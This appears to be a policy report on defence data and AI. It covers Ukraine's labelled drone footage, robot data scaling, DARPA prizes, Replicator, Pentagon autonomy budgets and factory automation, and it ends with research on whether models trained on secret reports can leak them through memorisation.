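The defence publisher Janes describes two of the first British projects. One is developing low-power AI chips for drones and other autonomous systems, and the other uses Ukrainian data to help turn fibre-optic cables into sensors. Antoniuk reports that the first technology from the partnership will guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors", and that later versions could protect airports and prisons. People who object to the reuse of military data could cite this as an example, since Ukraine recorded the data to fight an invasion.

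Raw footage is much more plentiful than labelled frames. Enabled Intelligence, an American company, plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). At 25 frames a second, that is 45 billion frames, 9,000 times as many as Avengers holds. Most will be nearly identical to the frame before, and someone still has to choose and label the useful ones.

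Ukraine also benefits from drawing most of its frames from one system. In the United States, each armed service labels and stores data in its own way. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a service that wants to retrain another's model may find that its own data has the wrong labels or format. Courtney considers common standards for describing datasets and models the most useful fix. Hegseth's order to catalogue all data helps people find a dataset but does not make it compatible with others.

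### What Ukraine has measured

The most specific public figures come from the Ukrainian defence ministry, which says that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

This figure is hard to interpret because the ministry does not say how it counted the targets that nobody identified, how often the software raised a false alarm, or how many targets analysts would have found without it. "Help to identify" could mean that the software spotted a tank before anyone else or that it drew a box around one the pilot was already watching. The figure is also not comparable with the 29.3% in the European study, which measures something else.

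There is even less evidence on guidance and navigation. *Development of interceptor drones*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net, lists steering drones to their targets and navigating without GPS by day and night among front-line uses, but gives no error rates. The ministry says its newest interceptors already destroy targets autonomously. Comparing their hit rate with that of the same interceptors running software trained on other images would help show what the data contributed.

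Demand for the data is some evidence of its value, since the drone makers that have applied for it learn quickly whether their products work. The evidence is weak, because access also brings contacts with the Ukrainian ministry and a chance to sell to it. Labelled combat images probably improve software that looks for the same Russian equipment from the same kinds of drone, but this is only a plausible guess. How much they would help in a different war is unknown.

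### How robots improve with more data

Developers of robot models often describe the effect of more data with a power law:

E = a × N^(−b)

In the equation E = aN^(−b), E is the share of attempts that fail and N is the amount of training data. The constant a sets the failure rate at the start, and b sets how quickly it falls as N grows. If b is 0.3 and a robot fails 40% of the time after training on 1,000 hours of data, it would fail about 20% of the time after 10,000 hours and about 10% after 100,000. Each halving of the failure rate takes ten times as much data, so the first few thousand hours reduce failures far more than the same number later on.

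*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that robots' performance in unfamiliar settings followed roughly a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. Once there were enough demonstrations for each place or object, adding more made very little difference. The study used more than 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks, in new places and with new objects. Those tasks were simple, so an afternoon of data collection may not be enough for harder work such as engine repair.

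People who build large datasets take a similar view. Open X-Embodiment, the open collection mentioned earlier, combines about 2,000 hours of data from 22 kinds of robot. Karl Pertsch, one of its organisers, told Davison in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that most of the contributions came from tidy laboratories. So for one component, DROID, 50 people on three continents recorded robots in realistic settings, including students' homes. Pertsch says the open models that adapt best to new situations are trained on DROID.

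Outdoor robots also need data from different seasons. Fabian Schmidt of Esslingen University recorded the same five outdoor sites in all four seasons. Software that works out a robot's position from camera images was less accurate in summer and autumn, when there was more vegetation, than in winter and spring. A defence department could be an especially useful source of such data because its vehicles operate in mud, snow and dust all year round.

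Data from one robot can sometimes help another. Pertsch describes a robot that picked up a Coke can although its own training data contained none, because other robots in the pool had handled them. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), the collection's original paper, reports a broader test. At laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the whole pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the method each laboratory had developed for its own robot. Where a robot already had plenty of data, a model of the same size gained nothing from the pool, but a much larger model did.

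A defence department with forty hours of video from a mine-clearing robot is in the same position as the small laboratories, so it would probably gain a lot from civilian data. The benefit to companies from defence data is less certain, because a company that already has 100,000 hours of recordings may learn little from those forty.

### A hundred depot workstations

If the Pentagon fitted 100 workstations in its repair depots with cameras, force sensors and tools that record their own movements, and each recorded one full-time shift (2,000 hours a year), the depots would produce 200,000 hours of data annually. That is 100 times the size of Open X-Embodiment and about twice the 100,000 hours that Scale AI, which has moved into robotics, told Davison it had collected in a year. The equipment would cost $5 million to $15 million at the prices An gives for a recording rig, and the Pentagon would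 be paying the mechanics anyway.

Much of this would be of little use to a developer. The fractions below are guesses, chosen to show how quickly the total shrinks.

| Step | Assumption | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Record every shift | 100 workstations at 2,000 hours each | 200,000 |
| Leave out waiting, walking and paperwork | Mechanics work on parts half the time | 100,000 |
| Leave out repetition | One hour in ten shows a new part, tool or fault | 10,000 |
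| Leave out what the Pentagon will not release | Reviewers clear half | 5,000 |

The remaining 5,000 hours are two and a half times as much as Open X-Embodiment contains, but only a twentieth of Scale AI's total. The comparison with Scale AI makes the depots' footage look somewhat smaller than it should, because Scale AI's recordings must contain repetition too. If reviewers cleared only a tenth of the varied footage, 1,000 hours would remain. Developers could use all 10,000 varied hours if they trained inside a secure enclave, where nothing has to be released.

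Recordings are less useful still if they show human hands. Hao-Shu Fang of the University of Maryland thinks that recording people at their ordinary work, with sensors for touch and movement, would collect data much faster than having them steer robots. Pertsch agrees that such recordings are useful but says that fine control will still require a large amount of data from robots themselves. A mechanic can feel a screw thread catch and ease off, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper may be unable to copy that.

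Under the power law, the benefit of new data depends on how much relevant data a developer already has, so the total number of hours can mislead. Suppose b is 0.3 again and a developer has 100,000 hours of civilian data. If all the hours were equally relevant, adding 5,000 would cut failures by only about 1.5%, and adding the full 200,000 would cut them by about 28%. But the developer might have only ten hours of anyone fitting a fuel pump, and adding 500 hours of that job from the depots would cut failures at it by more than two-thirds. The depot data would therefore help robots that repair engines a great deal, but would do little for robots in general.

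Where the Pentagon put the equipment would also matter. A hundred workstations in one depot would share the same lighting, benches and toolkits. If Lin and colleagues' results carry over to repair work, one workstation at each of a hundred bases would produce better training data from the same number of hours, though installation and security would cost more.

China could match the volume. The training centre in Beijing that An describes employs hundreds of workers and covers 16 categories of task, from car assembly to elderly care. If only 100 of them recorded full-time, they would also produce 200,000 hours a year. But the centre probably doesn't have many worn-out military parts, such as helicopter gearboxes, for them to work on.

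### What robots already do with civilian data

Robots are improving quickly with no reported help from military data. Google DeepMind announced its newest robot models in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running them picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Work in an army's spare-parts warehouse requires much the same skill, so defence data would probably add least there. A 4% failure rate might be acceptable for parts such as door handles but not for ammunition.

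General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be about ten percentage points higher or lower, and the simulation leaves out practical difficulties such as greasy bolts. But the result raises the possibility, as Llama 3 did for Army exams, that a better general model could overtake one trained at great expense on specialised data.

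Neither result says much about repairing unfamiliar machines outdoors, where defence departments have the most to offer.

### A comparison that would settle it

A fair test would use three copies of one current model. Developers would leave the first copy as it was, train the second on extra civilian data, and train the third on the same amount of defence data. All three would attempt the same military and civilian tasks. Without the second copy, nobody could tell whether the third had improved because its extra data came from a defence department or because it had more data. For language models, the first copy should have access to the relevant documents through retrieval.

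The test material should come from units and depots that supplied no training data. Pentagon rules already require something close to this. Courtney notes that the government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data. The test also has to be large, because distinguishing reliably between success rates of 90% and 92% would take more than 3,000 attempts per model. At five minutes per attempt, a robot would need more than 250 hours.

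Ukraine could run the image version now by training the same detector with and without the Avengers frames, testing both on footage from a later month and a different part of the front, and publishing the missed targets and false alarms. The Pentagon could start with a few workstations and a single repair job.

Whoever runs the test should repeat it when the next general model comes out. If the new model does as well without defence data as the old one did with it, the data gave developers only a few months' lead. If training on the data improves the new model as much as it improved the old one, the department's data provides a gain that developers cannot get by waiting for a better general model.

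## Whether defence agencies have sped up robotics and manufacturing

A defence agency can speed up robotics without sharing data, by offering prizes, buying robots in large numbers or paying for factories. The United States has tried all three. Its prizes helped start the driverless-car industry, although 15 years passed between the first successful race and a driverless taxi service open to the public. The record on drones and factories is shorter, and it is harder to judge because most of the favourable figures come from people who ran the programmes or sell the products.

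### DARPA's races and the humanoid contest

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research for the Pentagon. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle got furthest, but it got stuck after just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 starters finished, and Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 got further than the best vehicle of 2004.

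Two hours before the race, DARPA gave each team a computer file of points along the route. Nobody could steer the vehicles during the race, so each had to use its own sensors to find the track between the points and avoid rocks and ditches. Stanford's car used lasers to find smooth ground a short distance ahead, then searched its camera image for more ground that looked the same. It could drive faster because this method detected smooth ground farther ahead.

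Under an ordinary research contract, the agency pays whether or not the idea works. In DARPA's prize contest, the teams raised most of their own money, and DARPA kept the $1 million prize in 2004 because no team won it. DARPA also did not have to guess in advance which design would succeed, so it could admit people who would never have won a military contract. The shared course probably mattered as much as the money. Every vehicle faced the same conditions on the same day, so engineers and investors could see which methods worked without relying on promotional claims.

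The armed forces gained little from the races for a long time. In 2000, Congress had set a goal that a third of their ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and they fell far short of it. Civilian companies made use of the races sooner. DARPA held a third race in 2007, through mock city streets with traffic. Google then hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started a driverless-car project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. David Hall, a loudspeaker manufacturer who had entered the desert races, developed a spinning lidar that most of the 2007 finishers carried and that driverless-car companies later bought.

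DARPA's humanoid contest has had a weaker effect so far. The agency began it after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where radiation kept workers away from equipment they needed. It lent several teams Atlas robots made by Boston Dynamics and paid for a free simulator in which anyone could test software. In the final, in June 2015, each robot had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. DARPA deliberately interrupted the radio link to the operators. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and several robots fell over. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took about 44 minutes.

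Humanoids began regular paid work in warehouses in 2024, nine years after the contest, when the American company Agility Robotics supplied its Digit robots to a logistics firm. By then many developers had replaced the hand-written controllers of 2015 with software that learned from simulation or demonstrations. The contest therefore probably contributed more through the people it trained and the simulator it paid for than through its winning methods.

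### Replicator

Large orders can also speed up an industry, because manufacturers build production lines when they expect enough orders to keep them busy. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to give troops "multiple thousands" of autonomous machines within two years. The plan called for machines that commanders could accept losing, in numbers large enough to help offset China's advantage in ships and missiles. Hicks also hoped to strengthen American drone manufacturers against their Chinese rivals.

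*Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and her former speechwriter Sherman, is an insiders' account of how the Replicator programme worked. Normally a regional command states a need, the Joint Staff then confirms it, and an armed service then finds a product, which can take one to two years in all. The Replicator team did these steps at the same time, and sometimes settled them on a single secure call. Hicks approved the first systems just before Christmas 2023, less than four months after the announcement, and troops had the first deliveries by early summer 2024. The first phase cost about $1 billion over two years.

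No one has published a count of what had arrived by the August 2025 deadline. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until that summer, said at a Brookings Institution event that the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, 2025). Allen nonetheless judged the phase "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*).

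The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also says that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by the deadline. It is probably repeating Allen's remark, which described deliveries up to June, because it attributes the figure to a former defence official and links to a Brookings event. Critics such as the magazine Responsible Statecraft have nonetheless cited it as independent confirmation. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, say they do not know whether the programme met its goal. It was clearly far behind two months before the deadline, and could have met the goal only if a great many of the drones on contract arrived at the end.

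Even the full target was small compared with the number of uncrewed systems used in the war that inspired it. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers have estimated Ukraine's use of cheap uncrewed systems at up to 10,000 a month.

Technical and budget problems may explain the shortfall. Some systems had glitches and the Pentagon had trouble making them work together, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Responsible Statecraft. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which largely froze spending. Replicator's managers had counted on a normal budget process because they had promised to work without special funds.

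The programme may have helped suppliers more than it increased stocks of drones. By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them outside the traditional defence industry. Many had never held a Pentagon contract. These are the Pentagon's own figures, and they do not show how many of the companies built new production lines, or would have built them without the programme.

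Hicks and Sherman compare Replicator with an earlier crash programme for armoured trucks that could survive roadside bombs. Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed that programme through during the Iraq war against the advice of senior officials. The Pentagon bought tens of thousands of trucks, and troops who rode in them had about 75% fewer casualties than those in the lighter Humvees. But the trucks used proven technology, and the programme had an almost unlimited wartime budget. Replicator had neither advantage, so its slower start does not show that its managers did worse. The comparison suggests that a buyer can increase production of a finished product much more easily than it can speed up development of an unfinished one.

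### The programmes that followed

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times (2025). A separate task force took over Replicator's second phase, which buys defences against small drones, and made its first purchase in January 2026.

New targets have been more ambitious, but not always easier to check. The Army aims to have uncrewed systems "in every Division by the end of 2026", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A division has more than ten thousand soldiers, so the Army could meet that goal with very few drones per division. The Army secretary's aim of buying at least a million drones within two to three years is much easier to measure.

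The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme also borrows an idea from DARPA. Military operators fly small attack drones from competing companies over the same test range, and the companies with the best scores get orders. The Pentagon planned four rounds, at a cost of about $1 billion, with fewer companies and lower prices each time. If it publishes each round's scores and deliveries, outsiders will be able to follow the programme's progress better than they could Replicator's.

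### Requests and real money

Officials often cite budget requests as evidence of progress. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for undersea craft and $210 million for ground systems, with most of the rest for other autonomy work. The Pentagon had not listed autonomy as a separate category before, so there is no earlier total for comparison.

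Ground systems made up less than 2% of that request. Robots that clear mines or carry ammunition belong to this smallest category, so the headline figure mainly reflects demand for drones rather than for robots that handle objects.

The Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Of this, $53.6 billion was in a separate request for one-off money under the name Drone Dominance. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that less than a third of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion, was for buying uncrewed machines. The rest was $14.4 billion for defences against other countries' drones, $13.5 billion for supply networks, $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion for people, training and upkeep.

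The Trump administration wanted Congress to approve the one-off money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The committees wrote their bills without that money (Forecast International, *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans*, 2026). On 23 November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). Summaries from the House Appropriations Committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee (*Defense, 2027*) give a better idea of what the group may get.

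| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received in fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion |
| House committee bill for fiscal 2027 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee bill for fiscal 2027 | $3 billion in added money |

Even the House figure would more than quadruple the group's budget, but it is less than 2% of the request. Companies that hired staff in expectation of the larger amount may regret it. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on drones and munitions depends on steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. The committee has a point about factories, because a manufacturer that borrows for ten years to build a production line needs more than one year of orders.

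Private investors have been less hesitant. They put a record $19.8 billion into defence technology companies in the first three months of 2026, according to Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026), which two robotics researchers wrote for the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The researchers think private money has followed the Pentagon's priorities. The wars in Ukraine and Iran may also have attracted investors to drones, regardless of what the Pentagon asked for.

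### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command to buy and operate autonomous machines for all the armed forces. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that let the Army or Navy organise and equip its own forces. The Pentagon aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027 but first needs Congress to pass a law, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up its own branch of the command.

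Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is trying out the idea. Its leaders are Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They want front-line units to work directly with engineers and control more of the money. A unit whose drones keep losing their radio link could then pay a company to fix them without waiting for headquarters. Hegseth also announced new military specialisms for people who operate autonomous systems.

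The command might correct a weakness in Replicator, whose managers had to persuade each armed service to buy and run the machines. Hicks and Sherman chose that arrangement because they feared that a central office would achieve its immediate goal but leave the services' habits unchanged. Hegseth instead plans to rely on a central command. Nobody can measure its results until it has a budget and starts buying.

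### Foundation's Phantom

Humanoid robots have received much less military funding than drones. Foundation, which makes the Phantom humanoid, had at least $18 million in contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force by February 2026, according to federal contracting data that NBC Bay Area reviewed (Abdullahi, 2026, *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration*). The contracts covered research, logistics and equipment manufacturing. Foundation was testing the Phantom in non-combat roles and planned to send two unarmed robots to Ukraine for reconnaissance.

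Neither Foundation nor the armed services have published results from these trials, such as how long a Phantom works before it fails or how often a person has to take over. Later reporting also disputes some of the company's claims about its contracts and deployments. The armed forces have paid for humanoid research, but there is no public evidence that it has produced a robot they can use.

The numbers are also tiny beside the civilian market. Abdullahi reports figures from the research firm Omdia showing that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and that China accounted for roughly 90% of them. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree hoped to ship up to 20,000 in 2026. Unitree signed the pledge not to arm general-purpose robots, so it has at least publicly renounced the market Foundation is pursuing.

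### Shipyards, munitions plants and parts makers

The Pentagon also pays for faster production. The Navy announced in December 2025 that it would spend $448 million on Ship OS, shipyard software from Palantir that combines schedules, inventory and engineering records. In Section 225 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Congress ordered the Army to automate more of its munitions production. In July 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to require fuller maps of critical defence supply chains, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. Hadrian, a California company, runs highly automated factories that make metal parts for weapons, ships and spacecraft.

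| Effort | Money | Target | Result made public | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship OS | $448 million from the Navy | Faster submarine building first, then surface ships | One planning task cut from 160 hours to under 10 minutes | The Navy and its contractors |
| Munitions automation | None named in the law | More output and less handling of explosives, with no figures | None | The Army, which had to brief Congress by March 2026 |
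| Hadrian | $260 million from investors and lenders in July 2025, plus defence orders | New staff able to do useful work within 30 days | Company statements | Hadrian |
| Supply-chain maps | None named in the fact sheet | Fuller maps of critical supply chains | None yet | Nobody yet |

The Ship OS result comes from a trial at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat. In another trial, at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, the time needed for material reviews fell from weeks to less than an hour. The savings are impressive, but 160 hours is only four weeks of one planner's time, and a submarine takes years to build. The Navy did not say how often planners do this task or whether the new schedules were better. The number of submarines delivered would be a more useful measure. American shipyards have been building about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, and the Navy wants two.

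The munitions law passed as part of the annual defence act for fiscal 2026. It covers plants that the government owns and contractors run. It requires the Army to develop safe robotic systems for loading, assembling and packing munitions, to protect the factories' data from hackers, and to train the workforce. Using robots to pack explosives makes the work safer by keeping people away from them. But Congress set no production target, so the annual briefings it receives could be favourable without showing whether the plants make more shells.

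The Army has had trouble with automated munitions plants before. It wanted to make 100,000 artillery shells a month by October 2025, up from about 14,000 before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A new plant with largely automated production lines opened in Texas in May 2024 to help, but the lines took longer to start than planned. In 2025 the Army was making only about 40,000 shells a month, and much of the increase came from older plants.

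Trump's order on supply chains may help find hidden weaknesses, such as two missile programmes that depend on the same small foundry. The White House summary of the order does not mention AI, although press discussion has linked the two. According to the summary, the Pentagon must start writing rules that require more comprehensive mapping of supply chains. Contractors could comply using a spreadsheet, but AI would be useful for searching millions of purchase records to find suppliers several steps down the chain, if contractors are willing to hand those records over.

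### One valve through an AI-assisted factory

Suppose a submarine in a repair yard needs a new bronze valve body, and the original supplier has closed. The following steps combine what companies such as Hadrian do with what the Navy wants from Ship OS.

1. The yard's software finds the drawing and checks whether any other submarine has a spare. It also works out which later jobs have to wait for the valve.
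2. At the parts factory, a program reads the dimensions from the drawing and marks anything unclear. An engineer answers its questions, for example whether an old note about surface finish still applies.
3. The program chooses cutting tools and writes the path that each will follow through the metal. A machinist checks a simulation of the cut.
4. Scheduling software finds a free machine and orders the bronze.
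5. A robot arm loads the metal, the machine cuts it, and sensors record force and vibration so that the software can stop a worn tool before it ruins the part.
6. A probe measures the valve and compares it with the drawing. An inspector decides what to do about any difference.
7. The software assembles the certificates that prove where the metal came from and who tested it. The yard's schedule updates when the part ships.

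AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. The times below are invented, but they show why saving a lot of time on one task can shorten delivery only slightly.

| Stage | Days before | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read the drawing and program the machine | 5 | 1 |
| Wait for the metal | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for a free machine | 10 | 4 |
| Cut the part | 1 | 1 |
| Inspect it and complete the paperwork | 14 | 7 |
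| Ship and fit it | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 43 |

Programming is five times as fast, but the valve arrives only 28% sooner. If the factory cut programming to ten minutes and changed nothing else, it would save about five days in sixty. The wait for metal would still take a third of the original time, because better software does not give foundries more capacity to cast bronze. The Navy's figures on planning hours therefore cannot replace figures on ship production.

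Making the valve also produces useful data. The engineer's answers, the cutting forces and the inspector's measurements show how skilled people turn a drawing into a working part. Robot developers want this kind of physical data, and a company like Hadrian collects it as a by-product of military orders. The contract for each part determines whether the Pentagon may use the data and whether the company may use it to improve its civilian work.

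### China's training centres

China has put public money into an earlier stage of the process, through the robot training centres described at the start. One centre, which opened in Shanghai in January 2025, has room for more than a hundred humanoid robots from different manufacturers. The work is mostly civilian, and local governments and robot companies run many of the centres. The Chinese armed forces may still benefit, because government policy encourages them to use civilian technology.

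The United States has no military programme like it. At An's prices for a recording rig, the $210 million the Pentagon requested for ground autonomy in 2026 would buy between 1,400 and 4,200 rigs, not counting wages. The Pentagon had good reasons to spend that money on its own vehicles, but vehicles for one army produce much less shared data than a centre that many manufacturers can use.

China's approach is also unproven. Its manufacturers already led the world in humanoid shipments in 2025, when many of the centres were new or still under construction, so the centres' data cannot explain much of that lead. Some of the shipments went to the centres. UBTech, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, has won orders to equip several of them, including the one in Zigong. In those cases the government is paying for the data and creating the demand, and nobody can yet tell how many of these robots car factories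 would have bought with their own money.

### Whether military buyers slow civilian use

Some critics think military funding can hold robotics back, because military projects are secret, their requirements are unusual and their orders are too small to make parts cheaper. There is some evidence for each complaint.

Secrecy caused problems for Replicator. The Defense Innovation Unit, which coordinated the programme, had no authority to decide what was secret, so another office had to write the classification guide, which took until spring 2024. Managers did not name most of the companies they had chosen. Hicks and Sherman say they wanted to keep the details from Chinese and Russian intelligence, but acknowledge that the silence was hard on young companies, which need to show investors that they have customers. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted to announce more.

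Military requirements also lead companies away from civilian customers. An attack drone needs a warhead and protection against jamming, which a farmer inspecting crops will not pay for. According to *Robotics roadmaps*, the Pentagon pays for early research and specialised military machines, but its mandate does not cover the expensive work of turning them into commercial products. The American company iRobot sold thousands of PackBot robots to the armed forces, mainly for bomb disposal. Its civilian success came from a different product, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and it sold its military business in 2016.

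DARPA's desert races are the best reply. DARpA held them in public, set a problem that civilian drivers also have, and left the teams free to sell what they had invented. That suggests the trouble comes more from how a defence agency spends its money than from the spending itself. Orders for drones could help civilian companies in the same way if the drones shared motors, batteries and cameras with commercial models, but they will help much less if each programme specifies its own parts.

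Security rules do not always slow a company down. Before publicly naming a Replicator supplier, the Pentagon checked the company's defences against hackers and encouraged it to use the National Security Agency's free protection. This took time, but a drone manufacturer also loses civilian sales if a foreign competitor steals its designs.

### What would have happened anyway

No one can observe how robotics would have developed without DARPA's 2004 prize. The closest available evidence comes from places and industries that had no such prize, and it is mixed.

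Germany had an early lead in driverless cars. In 1995, after years of European public funding, a research car from a university in Munich drove itself most of the way to Denmark and back. Yet the first large driverless taxi companies developed in the United States. This fits the view that the races mattered, because they brought rival teams together just before Google began recruiting. But California also had far more venture capital and technology companies willing to lose money for a decade, which could also explain the outcome.

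The mining industry's experience weakens the case that DARPA sped up driverless vehicles. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put driverless haul trucks to work in a Chilean copper mine in 2008, twelve years before Waymo opened its service in Phoenix, and without a military prize. Driving is much easier to automate in a mine than in a city because the mine's owner controls all the traffic, but the example shows that companies will develop driverless vehicles on their own when the savings are large and the setting is simple. DARPA's races probably made the most difference on public roads, where success was too far off for most investors in 2004.

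To test whether Replicator helped, researchers could compare companies that won contracts with similar companies that narrowly missed out. The Pentagon considered more than 500 companies, so such a group exists. If the winners raised more private money, hired more engineers and cut their prices faster over the next few years, the contracts probably helped. Researchers would need the list of applicants and their scores, which the Pentagon has not released.

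Ship OS offers a better opportunity because the Navy plans to bring about 100 suppliers into the system and cannot connect them all at once. It could choose the order by lottery, then compare how often the first fifty and the last fifty deliver parts on time. The later group would lose a few months' use of the software, but the Navy would learn whether its $448 million was speeding up deliveries before it bought the system for the rest of the fleet.

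## Whether a model can learn from secret data without exposing it

A department can control who sees each secret report if a model only reads the reports at inference, but it loses that control if the model is trained on them. Each batch of reports slightly changes a very large number of weights, and the next batch changes the same weights again. The finished file has no separate section for each report that could be labelled with who may see it, so nobody can sort the weights by clearance later.

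### One model, two restricted programmes

Suppose an intelligence agency runs two restricted programmes. Programme A tracks a rival navy's submarines with an undersea sensor. Programme B has human sources in the shipyard that repairs them. Two hundred people are cleared to read A's reports and 150 to read B's, including 20 who are cleared for both. To save money, the agency trains one model on all the reports and gives it to everyone cleared for either programme.

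An analyst cleared only for A asks why a submarine left port three weeks late. The model answers that the yard had to replace a cracked pump seal. That information came from a welder whom B had recruited, and no sensor could have detected it. The analyst has now seen a secret she isn't cleared for, probably without realising it, because the answer names no source. She may repeat it in a report that goes to forty more people. If the rival navy obtains that report, its investigators can look for the source among the people who knew about the seal.

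Nobody attacked the model in this example, and a filter that blocks secret words would not have helped, because "pump seal" is not a secret phrase. The agency could treat the model like a document based on several restricted sources, which by the usual rule carries all of their restrictions. But then only 20 of the 330 people, those cleared for both programmes, could use it. If B's managers later wanted to withdraw their reports, the agency would probably have to discard the model and train a new one without them.

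### How much a model can store

Whether this would happen depends on how much a model memorises. Memorisation is hard to measure because a model can produce a sentence from its training data without having stored it. For example, a model that can add can answer a sum correctly whether or not it has seen that sum before. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines memorisation by compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that having the model lets someone encode the text in fewer bits than general knowledge of the language would allow.

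To find the limit, the researchers trained small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits of information. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model could compress them only by memorising them. As the researchers added sequences, the total amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (another word for a weight).

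Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits, based on earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in a different experiment with small models. The constant evidently depends on the model and the task.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Suppose an army tunes this model on 200,000 secret reports of 500 words each. At about 3,000 characters a report and 8 bits a character, the reports contain 4.8 billion bits, a sixth of the model's capacity. The model could hold them all even at 0.8 bits per parameter. This is a ceiling rather than a prediction, because the weights also have to hold what the model learned earlier, and Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters.

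Limited capacity protects most of the internet text that models learn from. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 trillion tokens, so the model has less than a five-hundredth of a bit of capacity per token. Morris and colleagues found that when a dataset was large enough and contained no duplicates, their models could reproduce training text no better than similar text they had never seen. But secrets can be very short. A source's name and home town might take 100 bits, so storing these details for ten thousand sources would use about 0.003% of the Llama model's capacity.

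A model can also reveal a secret without repeating it. In some of the experiments by Morris and colleagues, an outsider could tell almost perfectly which texts a model had trained on, even though the model did not reproduce any of them. If an adversary learned this way that the Pentagon had trained a model on one of the adversary's internal memos, it would know that it had a spy or a hacked computer.

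### Repetition, rarity and timing

A secret becomes much easier to recover if it appears in many training records. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data they used to fine-tune four small models, some once and others up to 50 times. They then gave each model the words that came before a planted item and checked whether it produced the item.

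The models almost never reproduced items that appeared once in the training data. When items appeared ten times, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of them and Gemma 2 2B reproduced 88%. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none at ten appearances but 62% at fifty. A department therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions that is safe for one model is safe for another. The test also covered only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger models generally memorise more.

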